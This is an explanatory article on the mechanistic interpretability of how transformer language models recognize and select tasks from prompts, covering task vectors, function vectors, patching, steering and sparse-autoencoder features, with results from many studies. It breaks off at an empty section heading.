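# How language models recognize and select the task to perform

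## What it means for a language model to recognize and select a task

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation tools all work by repeating this operation, one token at a time. Users have no separate setting for choosing a task such as translating or counting, so the prompt has to indicate the task, and something inside the network has to produce the matching behavior.

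Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a capable model continues with "slow". After different examples, "fast →" could reasonably be followed by "faster", "quick" or the French "rapide". Researchers call the two worked pairs demonstrations, and they call it in-context learning when a model performs a task inferred from the prompt, with no change to its weights. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested seven open models on 18 such tasks, including antonyms. Without demonstrations, given only the query and the arrow, the models had an average accuracy of only 10 to 20%.

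To output "slow", the network must infer the relation "opposite of" from two pairs of words. That information must reach the end of the prompt, where the prediction forms, and the network must apply it to "fast" rather than "big". It must also give "slow" a higher probability than "faster", "quick" and "rapide". Recognition means inferring the relation from the examples, and selection means making that relation determine the answer over whatever else the prompt might support. A network can contain information that never affects its output, so recognition does not guarantee selection, and a good part of the research examines this gap.

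### Inside a transformer

Almost every language model in wide use is a transformer, a design that sends all the tokens of a prompt through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the process as refinement: each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates it. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write out the update for one layer. In words, and without a normalization step, it is:

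new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Because layers only add to the vector, its value at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything components have added so far. Researchers can therefore experiment by removing or replacing one term of the sum and observing what the later layers do.

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of many attention heads. A head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It scores each position it can attend to by comparing a "key" vector at that position with a "query" vector computed at the current position. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to mix "value" vectors, which hold the content to copy. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately, and studies of factual recall often trace stored knowledge to it.

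Depth matters because a head in layer 20 can use only what the first 19 layers have written. At the final arrow of the antonym prompt, the vector initially represents only an arrow, but by the last layer it must favor "slow" over every other token. Heads therefore have to bring in "fast" from one position back and something about the pairs from further back. One well-studied type, the induction head, attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copies it, which here means "cold" and "small". These words help indicate that the answer is a common English adjective, but neither is the answer, so some other part of the computation has to supply the antonym relation.

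### Patching, ablation, probes and steering

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the same part from another run, to test how that part affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the internal states, then runs the Colosseum prompt while replacing one state with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that state carries information about the landmark or something computed from it. The experimenter repeats this for every state of interest.

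The prompts determine what the experiment can find. To look for information about the task, one would pair the antonym prompt with "hot → hotter, big → bigger, fast →". Both prompts have the same query and final arrow, so if a patch at that arrow changes the answer from "slow" to "faster", it has moved information about the task.

What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is enough to restore the behavior, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the state is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the results differ. If an output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not recover the output, but corrupting A alone destroys it. If either component is enough, restoring A recovers the output even though corrupting A alone would not destroy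 it. A patch that swaps one task for another therefore shows that a state can carry the task for those prompts, but not whether other states in the model can carry it too.

Ablation removes a component or direction to see what depends on it, usually by overwriting it with zeros or with its average value. It is less precise because the state at the last arrow also reflects that the text is in English and in the form of a list, and ablation can destroy all of this at once. Ablation can also miss a component's role, since some models contain backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was unused.

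A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal states. If it can distinguish antonym prompts from translation prompts, that shows only that the states contain something that differs between them. As Barez and colleagues explain, the information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned a correlate of the task. Translation prompts contain French words, so a classifier that detects French would score well without any access to the task. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that training a probe for goals requires labeled cases, and it is not obvious where independent information about a system's goals would come from. The experimenter knows the labels for toy prompts because they wrote the tasks, but this is often not the case outside the laboratory.

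Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change behavior:

new state = old state + strength × steering vector

A steering vector is often computed by averaging a model's states on prompts that produce a behavior and subtracting the average of its states on prompts that do not. Researchers often combine steering with probes, because a probe tests whether information is present in the states and steering tests whether the model uses it. But Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may affect several features at once, or produce the behavior in a way the unaltered model does not. It may also stop working on a different kind of prompt. Successful steering is evidence that the vector has a causal influence on the behavior, but it falls well short of explaining how the model produces that behavior.

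### Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

"In-context learning" is a slightly misleading name. When the prompt gives examples of antonyms and a model answers "slow", it has probably not learned anything from them, because antonyms appeared many times in its training data. The examples may only need to indicate which familiar task to perform.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Across six language models, each used in two ways, performance mostly fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Demonstrations with text from an unrelated source lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, as did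 replacing the real labels with random English words, which lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models seemed to learn the topic, the possible answers and the format from the examples, but to get the link between input and answer from elsewhere. This fits a Bayesian account, in which demonstrations are evidence about which known task to perform.

The result did not hold at scale. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities. Task recognition is identifying a task the model already knows from pretraining; task learning is picking up a new input-output mapping from the demonstrations themselves. Their formal criterion for pure recognition is that the prediction depends on the inputs and the labels as two separate collections, and not on which label goes with which input. They compared three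 kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets:

- correct labels, which allow both abilities;
- random labels, which leave only recognition to work with;
- arbitrary symbols used consistently as labels, with all hints about the task removed, which call for learning.

With random labels, even models of 350 million parameters beat chance, but accuracy did not improve with larger models or more examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, accuracy rose with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with meaningless symbols as with correct natural labels. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues had used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, which is why the pairing of inputs with labels had seemed to matter so little.

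These experiments used GPT-3 and its contemporaries, which are years out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction between recognizing a task and learning one has held up better, though it is not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model coping with arbitrary symbols might be mapping them back onto concepts from pretraining, which would make some of its apparent learning an advanced kind of recognition. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

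The best evidence that the distinction corresponds to something inside the network comes from *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025). They scored every attention head in several Llama, Qwen and Yi models for its contribution to task recognition and to task learning, then ablated the top 3% for each. In Llama 3 8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads left most answers within the permitted labels, but the model chose the wrong label more often, and accuracy fell by about 30%.

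But Yang and colleagues use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan and colleagues did, to mean finding the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". The antonym prompt has no such closed set, and a model could predict that an English adjective comes next without identifying that it should be the opposite of "fast".

### What would count as an executive

A model could select tasks without containing anything that deserves to be called a selector. Most interpretability researchers do not use the word "executive", which comes from psychology, but it gives a demanding standard to measure their findings against. A mechanism counts as an executive if it passes four tests:

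1. It represents the task apart from the input. "Opposite of" should look much the same inside the model whether the query is "fast" or "rich".
2. The same parts serve many tasks. A component that matters only for antonyms belongs to the skill of producing antonyms.
3. Those parts settle conflicts. When a prompt supports two tasks, they determine which one wins.
4. Changing them changes behavior. Put a different task there, and the model performs that one.

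Probing can help establish whether a model represents a task, but showing that the representation controls the model's output requires an intervention. Passing one test implies little about the others. Yang and colleagues found that recognition heads recur across seven datasets more than learning heads do, which is some evidence of generality, and their ablations show that the model's answers depend on the recognition heads. However, all seven datasets involve text classification, and none of these experiments had two tasks compete.

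The idea of an executive goes back to experiments on human memory. In the early 1970s, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch asked people to hold irrelevant items in short-term memory while they reasoned, followed prose or learned word lists. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reports that a full memory load interfered only moderately with all three activities, and a small load hardly at all. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that short-term storage was only part of the system people think with. They proposed another part, the central executive, which has limited capacity and handles control processes that demand attention.

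They said little about how it worked. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice gave a better account, proposing that cues in the environment trigger well-learned routines for action, called schemata, which compete with one another. On their account, most everyday selection needs no executive, because in familiar situations the competition settles itself. In novel situations, or when the competition fails to settle, a supervisory attentional system biases it.

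In 2001, Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed a neural mechanism for this biasing. They argued that the prefrontal cortex maintains patterns of activity that represent goals, and that these patterns send signals to other brain regions that favor the pathways suited to the task. For example, someone who sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink color must override the stronger habit of reading the word. The signals from the maintained goal strengthen the weaker color-naming pathway enough for it to determine the response. Some researchers report finding roughly the same arrangement in transformers, where a steady internal state biases processing elsewhere without performing the task itself.

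All such proposals face the homunculus objection. If a little manager in the head picks the task, something must explain how the manager picks, and adding a second manager inside the first only repeats the problem. Hitch and colleagues accept that their original concept was wide open to this objection. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, argue that psychology never fully escaped it, because splitting the executive into functions like "inhibition" and "updating" can just produce more little managers without explaining how each one works. They propose instead that possible actions compete in a race. When a person sees crisps and a carrot, evidence builds up for each possible action, and the first to reach its threshold is carried out, without a separate controller choosing between them.

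In a transformer, the regress stops because every step is arithmetic with weights that training has fixed. The examples in a prompt can therefore produce a state that means "opposite of" without a further chooser. The objection still applies to explanations of the model, because calling an attention head a "task selector" only redescribes the behavior until someone shows what activates the head and how its output affects later layers.

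The term "task vector" has two meanings in this research. In work on in-context learning, it is a hidden state taken from a model as it reads demonstrations of a task, which makes the model perform the same task when inserted elsewhere. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the name from Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, who had coined it for a direction in weight space, meaning a change to the model's parameters rather than its hidden states.

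Researchers disagree about how centralized task selection is in a transformer. Some think a single compact vector represents the task, either as a hidden state or as a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. Others find task information spread over many positions and layers, in forms that change with the wording of the prompt. A third view is that models have many separate switches, such as those for refusing a request or changing language, and no central mechanism that chooses among them. The most recent proposal is that flexible behavior depends on a shared workspace called the J-space, a sparse set of internal states tied to words the model is disposed to say.

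## The view that one compact vector carries the task

In 2023 two research groups independently reported that a language model reading demonstrations forms a single vector that represents the task. When they inserted this vector into another prompt, the model performed the task even without demonstrations. On this view, recognizing the task produces one vector that an experimenter can save, move to another prompt or swap for a different one.

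### Separating the task from the query

Hendel and colleagues began with a comparison to ordinary machine learning. A conventional learning algorithm takes a training set and returns the parameters of a function, such as the slope of a line. After that it needs only the parameters to handle a new input. A transformer has no such division built in. It reads the demonstrations S and the query x as one string, and its answer could depend on the two together in any way at all. It could, for instance, look for the demonstration most similar to the query and adapt that answer, without ever representing a rule. Their hypothesis is that the computation nevertheless splits in two:

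T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here T is the transformer's output on the whole prompt. A turns the demonstrations into a task vector without using the query, and f applies this vector to the query without direct access to the demonstrations. In the tested version, the early layers at the final arrow compute A, and the remaining layers compute f.

In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the correct answer is "Yellow". An ordinary run on this prompt cannot test whether one vector carries the task, because at the final arrow the early layers can attend to the query, "Corn", and the later layers can attend to the demonstrations. The experimenters therefore replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the state at the final arrow after some layer L. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the state at the arrow in layer L with the saved one. The saved state cannot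 contain anything about corn, and the prompt in the second run has no demonstrations.

They chose L for each model using a separate set of examples, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of different sizes. Across their 18 tasks, from naming the next letter of the alphabet to translating words, the procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with ordinary demonstrations. Without the vector, accuracy was 10 to 20%. The runs with and without the vector differ only in the patched state, so for these tasks that state carries most of what the demonstrations contribute.

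The vectors also depended little on the examples used. The group generated 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both the demonstrations and the dummy query, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. This is good evidence that the model represents the task apart from the input, which is the first of the four tests of an executive.

They also decoded the vectors with a method now known as the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it came from the last layer and lists the words that state would make most likely. The top ten words for French-to-English translation included "English" and "equivalent", and those for naming the previous letter included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these descriptive words had appeared in the prompts. But the same lists also contained "Mason", "Santi" and "dit", so they support the interpretation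 only weakly.

### Building a vector from attention heads

The state at the final arrow also reflects the format and the language, so Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the part that identifies the task. As a simple first attempt, they averaged the layer-12 state of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, over many antonym prompts and added the average to the model's state on prompts without demonstrations. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

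To do better, they searched for the components responsible. They considered only attention heads, because heads move information from the demonstrations to the end of the prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that correctly demonstrate task t, keep the ones it answers correctly, and average the output of each head j at the last token. For n prompts p:

   ā(j, t) = (1/n) × Σ a(j, p)

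2. Shuffle the labels, so that the antonym prompt might read "hot → small, big → cold, fast →". This corrupted prompt, p′, keeps the words and the format but no longer demonstrates a consistent relation.

3. Run the model on p′ while replacing the output of one head with its average from step 1. The change in the probability of the correct answer y is the head's causal indirect effect:

   CIE(j, p′) = P(y | p′, with head j set to ā(j, t)) − P(y | p′)

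4. Do this for every head, and rank the heads by their average indirect effect:

   AIE(j) = average of CIE(j, p′) over all corrupted prompts and all tasks

5. Add up the average outputs of the heads in the top group, H. The sum is the function vector for task t:

   v(t) = Σ ā(j, t), over the heads j in H

The experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

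The corrupted prompts already contain the topic, the format and the possible answers, so a head that supplies only these should gain little in step 3 and rank low. The control is imperfect because models can guess some tasks even from shuffled labels, as Min and colleagues found.

Todd and colleagues used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads because, for most tasks, the benefit of adding more began to level off there. These ten lie mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, such as "cold" and "small". Three of them also behave like induction heads on sequences of repeated random tokens. Alone, even the strongest head raised the probability of the correct answer by only about 5 percentage points on average.

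Averaging over tasks in step 4 favors heads that matter for many of them, but the rankings for individual tasks were also fairly similar. This similarity meets the second test of an executive, at least among simple tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later applied the ranking to 37 tasks and named the heads that carry these vectors "FV heads". *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) used the top ten heads in the same way for relations in images.

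### How well the vectors transfer

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts with no demonstrations and on prompts with shuffled labels. They averaged the accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Heads used | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled labels | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
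| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so GPT-J's 57.5% means that the vector recovered somewhat more than half of the model's ability to answer them. Dropping this filter changed GPT-J's results very little.

On 34 additional tasks, accuracy with the vectors and no demonstrations averaged 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. In GPT-J, however, the vectors barely helped with giving synonyms, classifying sentiment, lowercasing a first letter or naming an athlete's sport.

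The crude method of adding GPT-J's average state reached only 9.5% accuracy on the six main tasks without demonstrations. This does not show that function vectors work better than the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, because they overwrote the state at the arrow instead of adding to it, and used different tasks and prompts.

To test whether a vector extracted from question-and-answer lists works in other formats, Todd and colleagues tried 20 other layouts. Without demonstrations, accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. They also tried ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it. Even in a sentence ending "can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%.

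With the English-French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily", means' with "tous les jours". It sometimes went on to write or translate whole sentences in French, so the vector encoded more than the one-word task in the demonstrations. But after "When I think of x, I usually", the model produced the right translation only 19.0% of the time with this vector. The experimenters added the vector again for every new token, so these tests do not show that a single insertion has a lasting effect.

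### Why the vector seems to trigger a computation

Despite its name, a function vector may be only a fixed offset that pushes the output toward the right sort of word. Researchers have long known that in some models such an offset between word vectors turns one word into a related one, such as a country into its capital.

Todd and colleagues argue that the vector does not directly raise the probability of the answer, because its effect depends on where they insert it. It works best in the early and middle layers, and its effect falls sharply to almost nothing in the late ones. In Llama 2 70B, the drop comes after about layer 48 of 80. The residual stream carries forward whatever is added to it, so a vector that directly raised the answer's probability should still work near the end. The drop suggests that components in the middle layers have to use the vector to carry out the task, which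 they can't do if it is inserted after them.

Another possible reason for the drop is that the residual stream usually grows in size with depth, so a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller part of a late state. But that should produce a gradual decline, whereas the drop was steepest in the largest models, where the vectors were also most effective in earlier layers.

Antonyms provide a separate argument. Suppose one offset v turned each word into its opposite:

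big + v = small, and small + v = big

Substituting the first equation into the second gives big + 2v = big, so v must be zero. Yet a single function vector makes the model produce opposites in both directions, so the function vector must do something other than shift one word vector onto another.

The third argument comes from decoding the vectors with the logit lens. The plural vector favored plural nouns and the capitals vector favored capital cities, as expected if the vectors simply made the right words more likely. But the antonym vector favored words like "lesser" and "negate", and the French vector favored mostly nonsense. Todd and colleagues then built artificial vectors that favored the same top 100 words as the real ones. The artificial vector reached 4.8% accuracy on antonyms, against 48.2% for the real one, and 58.1% on capitals, against 83.2%. A function vector therefore carries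 some information about the kind of answer, which is enough for much of the accuracy on capitals, but it usually has to carry other information too.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found similar results more recently, testing 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its vectors were differences between the average state with and without demonstrations, so they are not function vectors in the strict sense. They worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answer became readable with the logit lens only in layers 28 to 32. Some vectors that produced over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent lists of words.

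In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded although the logit lens could not decode the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. This count probably overstates how often steering works when the answer cannot be decoded. A more flexible probe decoded the answer in five of the ten. Nadaf also counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but counted the lens as successful only if it decoded the answer as the next token.

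Nadaf found that steering worked best on tasks the model could already do without demonstrations, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. The vectors seem to activate existing abilities rather than supply new ones, which is closer to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition than to task learning.

### Adding vectors to combine tasks

If a function vector represents a task, one might be able to build the vector for a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first item, and combined them to get the capital of the last:

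v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

The subtraction should cancel "first item" and leave "capital". With the list above, the combined vector should produce "Paris". They did the same for seven other operations on the last item. For five of the eight operations, the table compares the combined vector, used on a prompt without demonstrations, to ordinary prompts containing ten demonstrations.

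| Operation on the last item | GPT-J, ten demonstrations | GPT-J, combined vector | Llama 2 70B, ten demonstrations | Llama 2 70B, combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name its capital | 32% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 76% | 99% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 29% | 98% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 7% | 67% | 47% |
| French translation | 45% | 6% | 84% | 17% |

For capitals, the combined vector beat ten demonstrations in two of the three models, which is surprising because it was built without any demonstrations of that task. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it scored 37%, compared with 86% for ten demonstrations. The combined vector failed on the French task in all three models. But vectors extracted directly from demonstrations of that task also did badly, scoring 16% in GPT-J and 13% in the largest Llama, so adding vectors is not the main problem.

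Todd and colleagues suspect that when the method works, it does so because picking a word from the context and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms. All eight combinations pair these two steps, so the experiments do not address whether one can add tasks such as "summarize" and "translate".

### Extraction from instructions and without patching

People usually tell a chatbot what to do rather than give it ten examples. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from written instructions such as "Find the antonym", using more than 40 tasks and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They kept only tasks and instructions that the models could already follow.

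Pham and colleagues also changed how the heads are chosen. Todd's ranking is slow because it needs a separate run for every head on every prompt. They instead used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the network from the answer to estimate how much each component contributed to it. They marked the words in each instruction that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", and scored each head by the relevance of its attention to those words. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt and was about 500 times faster. The 20 heads it selected also gave better vectors than those chosen by Todd's ranking in all three models, by up to 19.4 percentage points.

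Their other change was to put each head's average output back at that head's own place in the network instead of adding the heads' outputs together. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. On antonyms, most of the remaining errors were near misses. Of 41 wrong answers, 17 were synonyms of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil", and nine were word beginnings, such as "un", that could have continued into a valid antonym.

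Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found task-carrying heads without any patching. A mean field, a term from physics, replaces many individual interactions with their average. For each head, the researchers averaged over a large body of text how much attention one kind of token pays to another. Together with the average content the head copies from each kind of token, this predicts what the head normally writes at, for example, a colon. They then gave the model prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" and measured how far each head departed from its normal output at the last colon:

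r(j) = average output of head j at the final colon of the task prompts − its predicted output at a colon in ordinary text

Heads with longer r(j) vectors rank higher. This ranking method needs one ordinary run per prompt and no corrupted prompts. The sum of the top heads' r(j) vectors also works as a function vector when inserted into the model.

The two methods agree more in some models than in others. In GPT-J, the mean-field ranking picked seven of Todd's ten heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tenses. A full match is too much to expect, because Todd's list averages over many tasks. When Adler and colleagues reran Todd's method on each task separately, it recovered seven, eight and seven of the ten. The vectors from the two sets of heads worked about equally well in GPT-J, with antonym accuracies of 85% and 86%, while ten random heads gave at most 1%.

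In Gemma-2-2B, a newer and smaller model, the two methods shared only two or three heads out of ten on each of six tasks. Todd's method chose heads in layers 12 to 15, while the mean-field method chose mostly from layers 6 to 9. Neither set was better overall. When each method used its own heads and vectors, Todd's scored 91% on capitals and 47% on past tenses, while the mean-field method scored 1% on capitals and 93% on past tenses. The best result for antonyms, 82%, came from combining Todd's heads with the mean-field vectors.

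Pham and colleagues also found that the attention heads they selected were mostly different from those selected by Todd's ranking for the same instructions. A high rank therefore does not mean that a head is the only place where the model keeps the task. Earlier heads may write task information that later heads pass on, and an experimenter could then extract it at either stage, but the transfer scores do not show whether this happens.

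Adler and colleagues also confirmed that summing the heads' contributions loses some of their effect. In Gemma, returning each head's contribution to its own layer gave an average accuracy of 57%, compared with 44% for adding a single summed vector. The positions of the heads in GPT-J may explain the difference. Six of Todd's ten heads lie between layers 11 and 24, but the standard experiment inserts the combined output of all ten at layer 9, before those six would normally have produced any output. A single vector is a good summary of what the heads contribute, but the model probably spreads these contributions over several layers.

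In GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, the vectors carried only part of the task. With the mean-field vector for capitals, the model named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but only one was correct. The vector specified the kind of answer but not the relation that determines which answer is correct. This resembles the narrow form of recognition that Yang and colleagues studied, where a model finds the set of possible labels but not the right one.

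### What the view does not claim

Neither founding paper claims to explain all of in-context learning. Hendel and colleagues say they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) makes some progress on how the vector forms. It reports that each example contributes a small task signal and that the model roughly adds these signals together.

The tasks are also very simple. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, and they warn that harder ones, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than a single vector. The largest model that Todd and colleagues tested, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023. Three studies from 2026, by Nadaf, by Pham and colleagues, and by Adler and colleagues, extracted vectors from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It is unclear how well these findings apply to current systems that work for hours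 on a programming project.

Successful insertion also does not show whether the model relies on the vector when the demonstrations are in its prompt. Hendel and colleagues offer some evidence that the vector dominates. When they gave a model demonstrations of one task and the vector for another, it mostly performed the vector's task.

A model may have more than one vector for a task even when transfer succeeds. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to (almost unrelated in direction to) those from multiple-choice prompts for the same concept.

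A vector can pass the usual checks while representing the wrong task. A 2026 forum post, *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check*, describes vectors meant to move a month forward by k months, extracted from Llama-3.2-3B using prompts that contained only a few different months. The vectors were almost identical when extracted from separate halves of the data, and inserting them tripled the model's accuracy. But regardless of k, they represented "name a month next to this one". Higher accuracy after insertion therefore shows which task a vector represents only if the test includes cases where simpler tasks would give different answers.

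## How the vector is built from examples and used by later layers

Inserting a task vector into a prompt shows what the vector can do, but not how a model builds it from a list of word pairs or uses it to produce an answer. Researchers have since traced much of this process, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Adding up the demonstrations

Todd and colleagues averaged each function vector over many prompts, which hides what any single demonstration contributes. The experiments in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* take the vector from one prompt at a time. The researchers blocked the final token's attention to everything except one demonstration and the query, then recorded the vector that the function-vector heads produced. Doing this for each of n demonstrations gives vectors v₁ to vₙ. They then looked for weights that rebuild the full vector:

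v(prompt) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each demonstration's weight depended only on its position in the list and was the same for every prompt in a batch. The rebuilt vectors still had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, where 1 means an identical direction. Inserting the rebuilt vectors into prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the real vectors' effect. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had already conjectured that task vectors form as linear combinations of the demonstrations.

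Some of this additivity comes from the transformer architecture, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions. But an additive fit could still have failed, since different heads can weight the demonstrations differently, and the state at each demonstration can depend on earlier demonstrations.

The heads also give more weight to demonstrations that make the task clear. Take the prompt "cut → cut, walk → walked, sing → sang, go →". The first pair fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while the other two fit only the past tense. Let P be the direction for past tense and C the direction for copying, and suppose (with invented numbers) that the three pairs contribute:

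v₁ = 0.5P + 0.5C, v₂ = P, v₃ = P

With weights of one third each, the sum is 0.83P + 0.17C, so past tense outweighs copying by about 5 to 1. If the heads give "cut → cut" a weight of 0.1 and the clear pairs 0.45 each, the sum is 0.95P + 0.05C, and the ratio rises to 19 to 1.

Real models shift their attention in this direction. In one test, each prompt had ten present-to-past pairs, only three of them unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention to the demonstrations. When the researchers stopped the demonstrations from attending to one another, the share was 32%, close to the 30% that an even split would give. In the "cut" prompt, later pairs cannot change the representation of the first pair, because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. The first pair's attention weight can still fall, since the weights sum to one and the later pairs can become better matches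 for the final token's query.

Attention between demonstrations could improve the vector by changing where the heads look (queries and keys) or what they copy from there (values). To separate the two, the researchers combined queries and keys from one run with values from another. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy after insertion, where a stands for the queries and keys, b for the values, 1 for normal attention between demonstrations and 0 for blocked attention. The credit due to queries and keys is then:

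½ [F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½ [F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

This was usually larger than the corresponding figure for values, and more consistently positive. Changes to the values sometimes made the vector worse.

The function-vector heads attended more to demonstrations that revealed the task. This differs from many theoretical models of in-context learning, in which attention favors demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query. One family of capitalization tasks was an exception, because the query word helped identify the task.

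### Detecting a task and triggering it

To find out what these vectors contain, researchers have used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a state x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the matching directions to rebuild x:

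f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ removes weak features, and training sets the matrices W and offsets b by minimizing the difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on active features. Researchers hope that people can tell what each feature means by looking at the text that activates it most.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this to Gemma-1 2B. Feeding a task vector directly into the autoencoder gave mostly irrelevant features, partly because a task vector averages many states, while the autoencoder was trained on individual ones. They therefore used gradient descent to adjust the feature strengths, preserving the vector's effect on the task with as few features as possible. This removed about 70% of the active features.

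The researchers call many of the remaining features task-execution features. In the ordinary phrase "hot and cold", the antonym feature activates on "and", just before the opposite appears. In lists of demonstrations, about 90% of these features' activation falls on the arrows. Working backward through the network, the researchers found task-detection features, which activate once a task has just been completed, for example on "cold" in "hot → cold". Almost 97% of their activation falls on the answers in the demonstrations, which Todd's heads also mainly attend to.

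Steering with a single execution feature usually helped one task, or a family of related tasks such as translation. This is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had selected the features for their effect on the task. Ablating the detection features was a better test, and it substantially reduced the activation of the matching execution features. The researchers held all attention patterns fixed, so the drop came from a change in the information the attention heads carried, not in which tokens they attended to. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

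These features are much more specialized than the attention heads. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated the most important features for one task, the model's performance on unrelated tasks was mostly preserved, whereas Todd's ten heads matter for many tasks. So the same heads seem to serve many tasks, while the features represent the task-specific content that those heads carry. The circuits found so far are far from complete, however. Circuits of 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, and the search left out the first ten of the model's 18 layers.

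### Induction heads and function-vector heads

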